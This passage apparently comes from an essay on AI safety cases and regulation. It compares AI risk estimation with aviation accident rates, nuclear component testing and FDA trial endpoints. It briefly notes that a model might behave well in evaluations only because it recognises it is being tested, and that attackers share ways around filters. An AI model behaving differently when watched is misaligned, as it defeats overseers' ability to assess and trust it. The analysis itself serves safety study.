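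Accident statistics make aviation's risk estimates credible. Over the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), airlines worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. No comparable figure exists for catastrophes caused by AI. The nuclear industry had a similar shortage of accident data, so it measured the failure rates of individual parts. AI companies can do some of this, for example by counting how often a monitor misses a staged attack, and they can search millions of transcripts for near misses.

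The parts of an AI safety case may fail together more often than pumps do. A model that recognises tests could behave well in several evaluations only because it is being tested, so five good results might provide little more evidence than one. Attackers who find a way around one filter can also share the method or try it on other filters. By contrast, a valve doesn't change its behaviour during an inspection, and most equipment failures are not caused by an opponent looking for the weakest point.

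The other large difference between drugs and AI is measurement. The FDA and a drug company can agree before a trial which result would count as success, such as fewer deaths after a year. Until such agreements are common in AI, even a regulator with the FDA's full powers would often have to decide whether a model is too dangerous without an accepted way to measure the danger.
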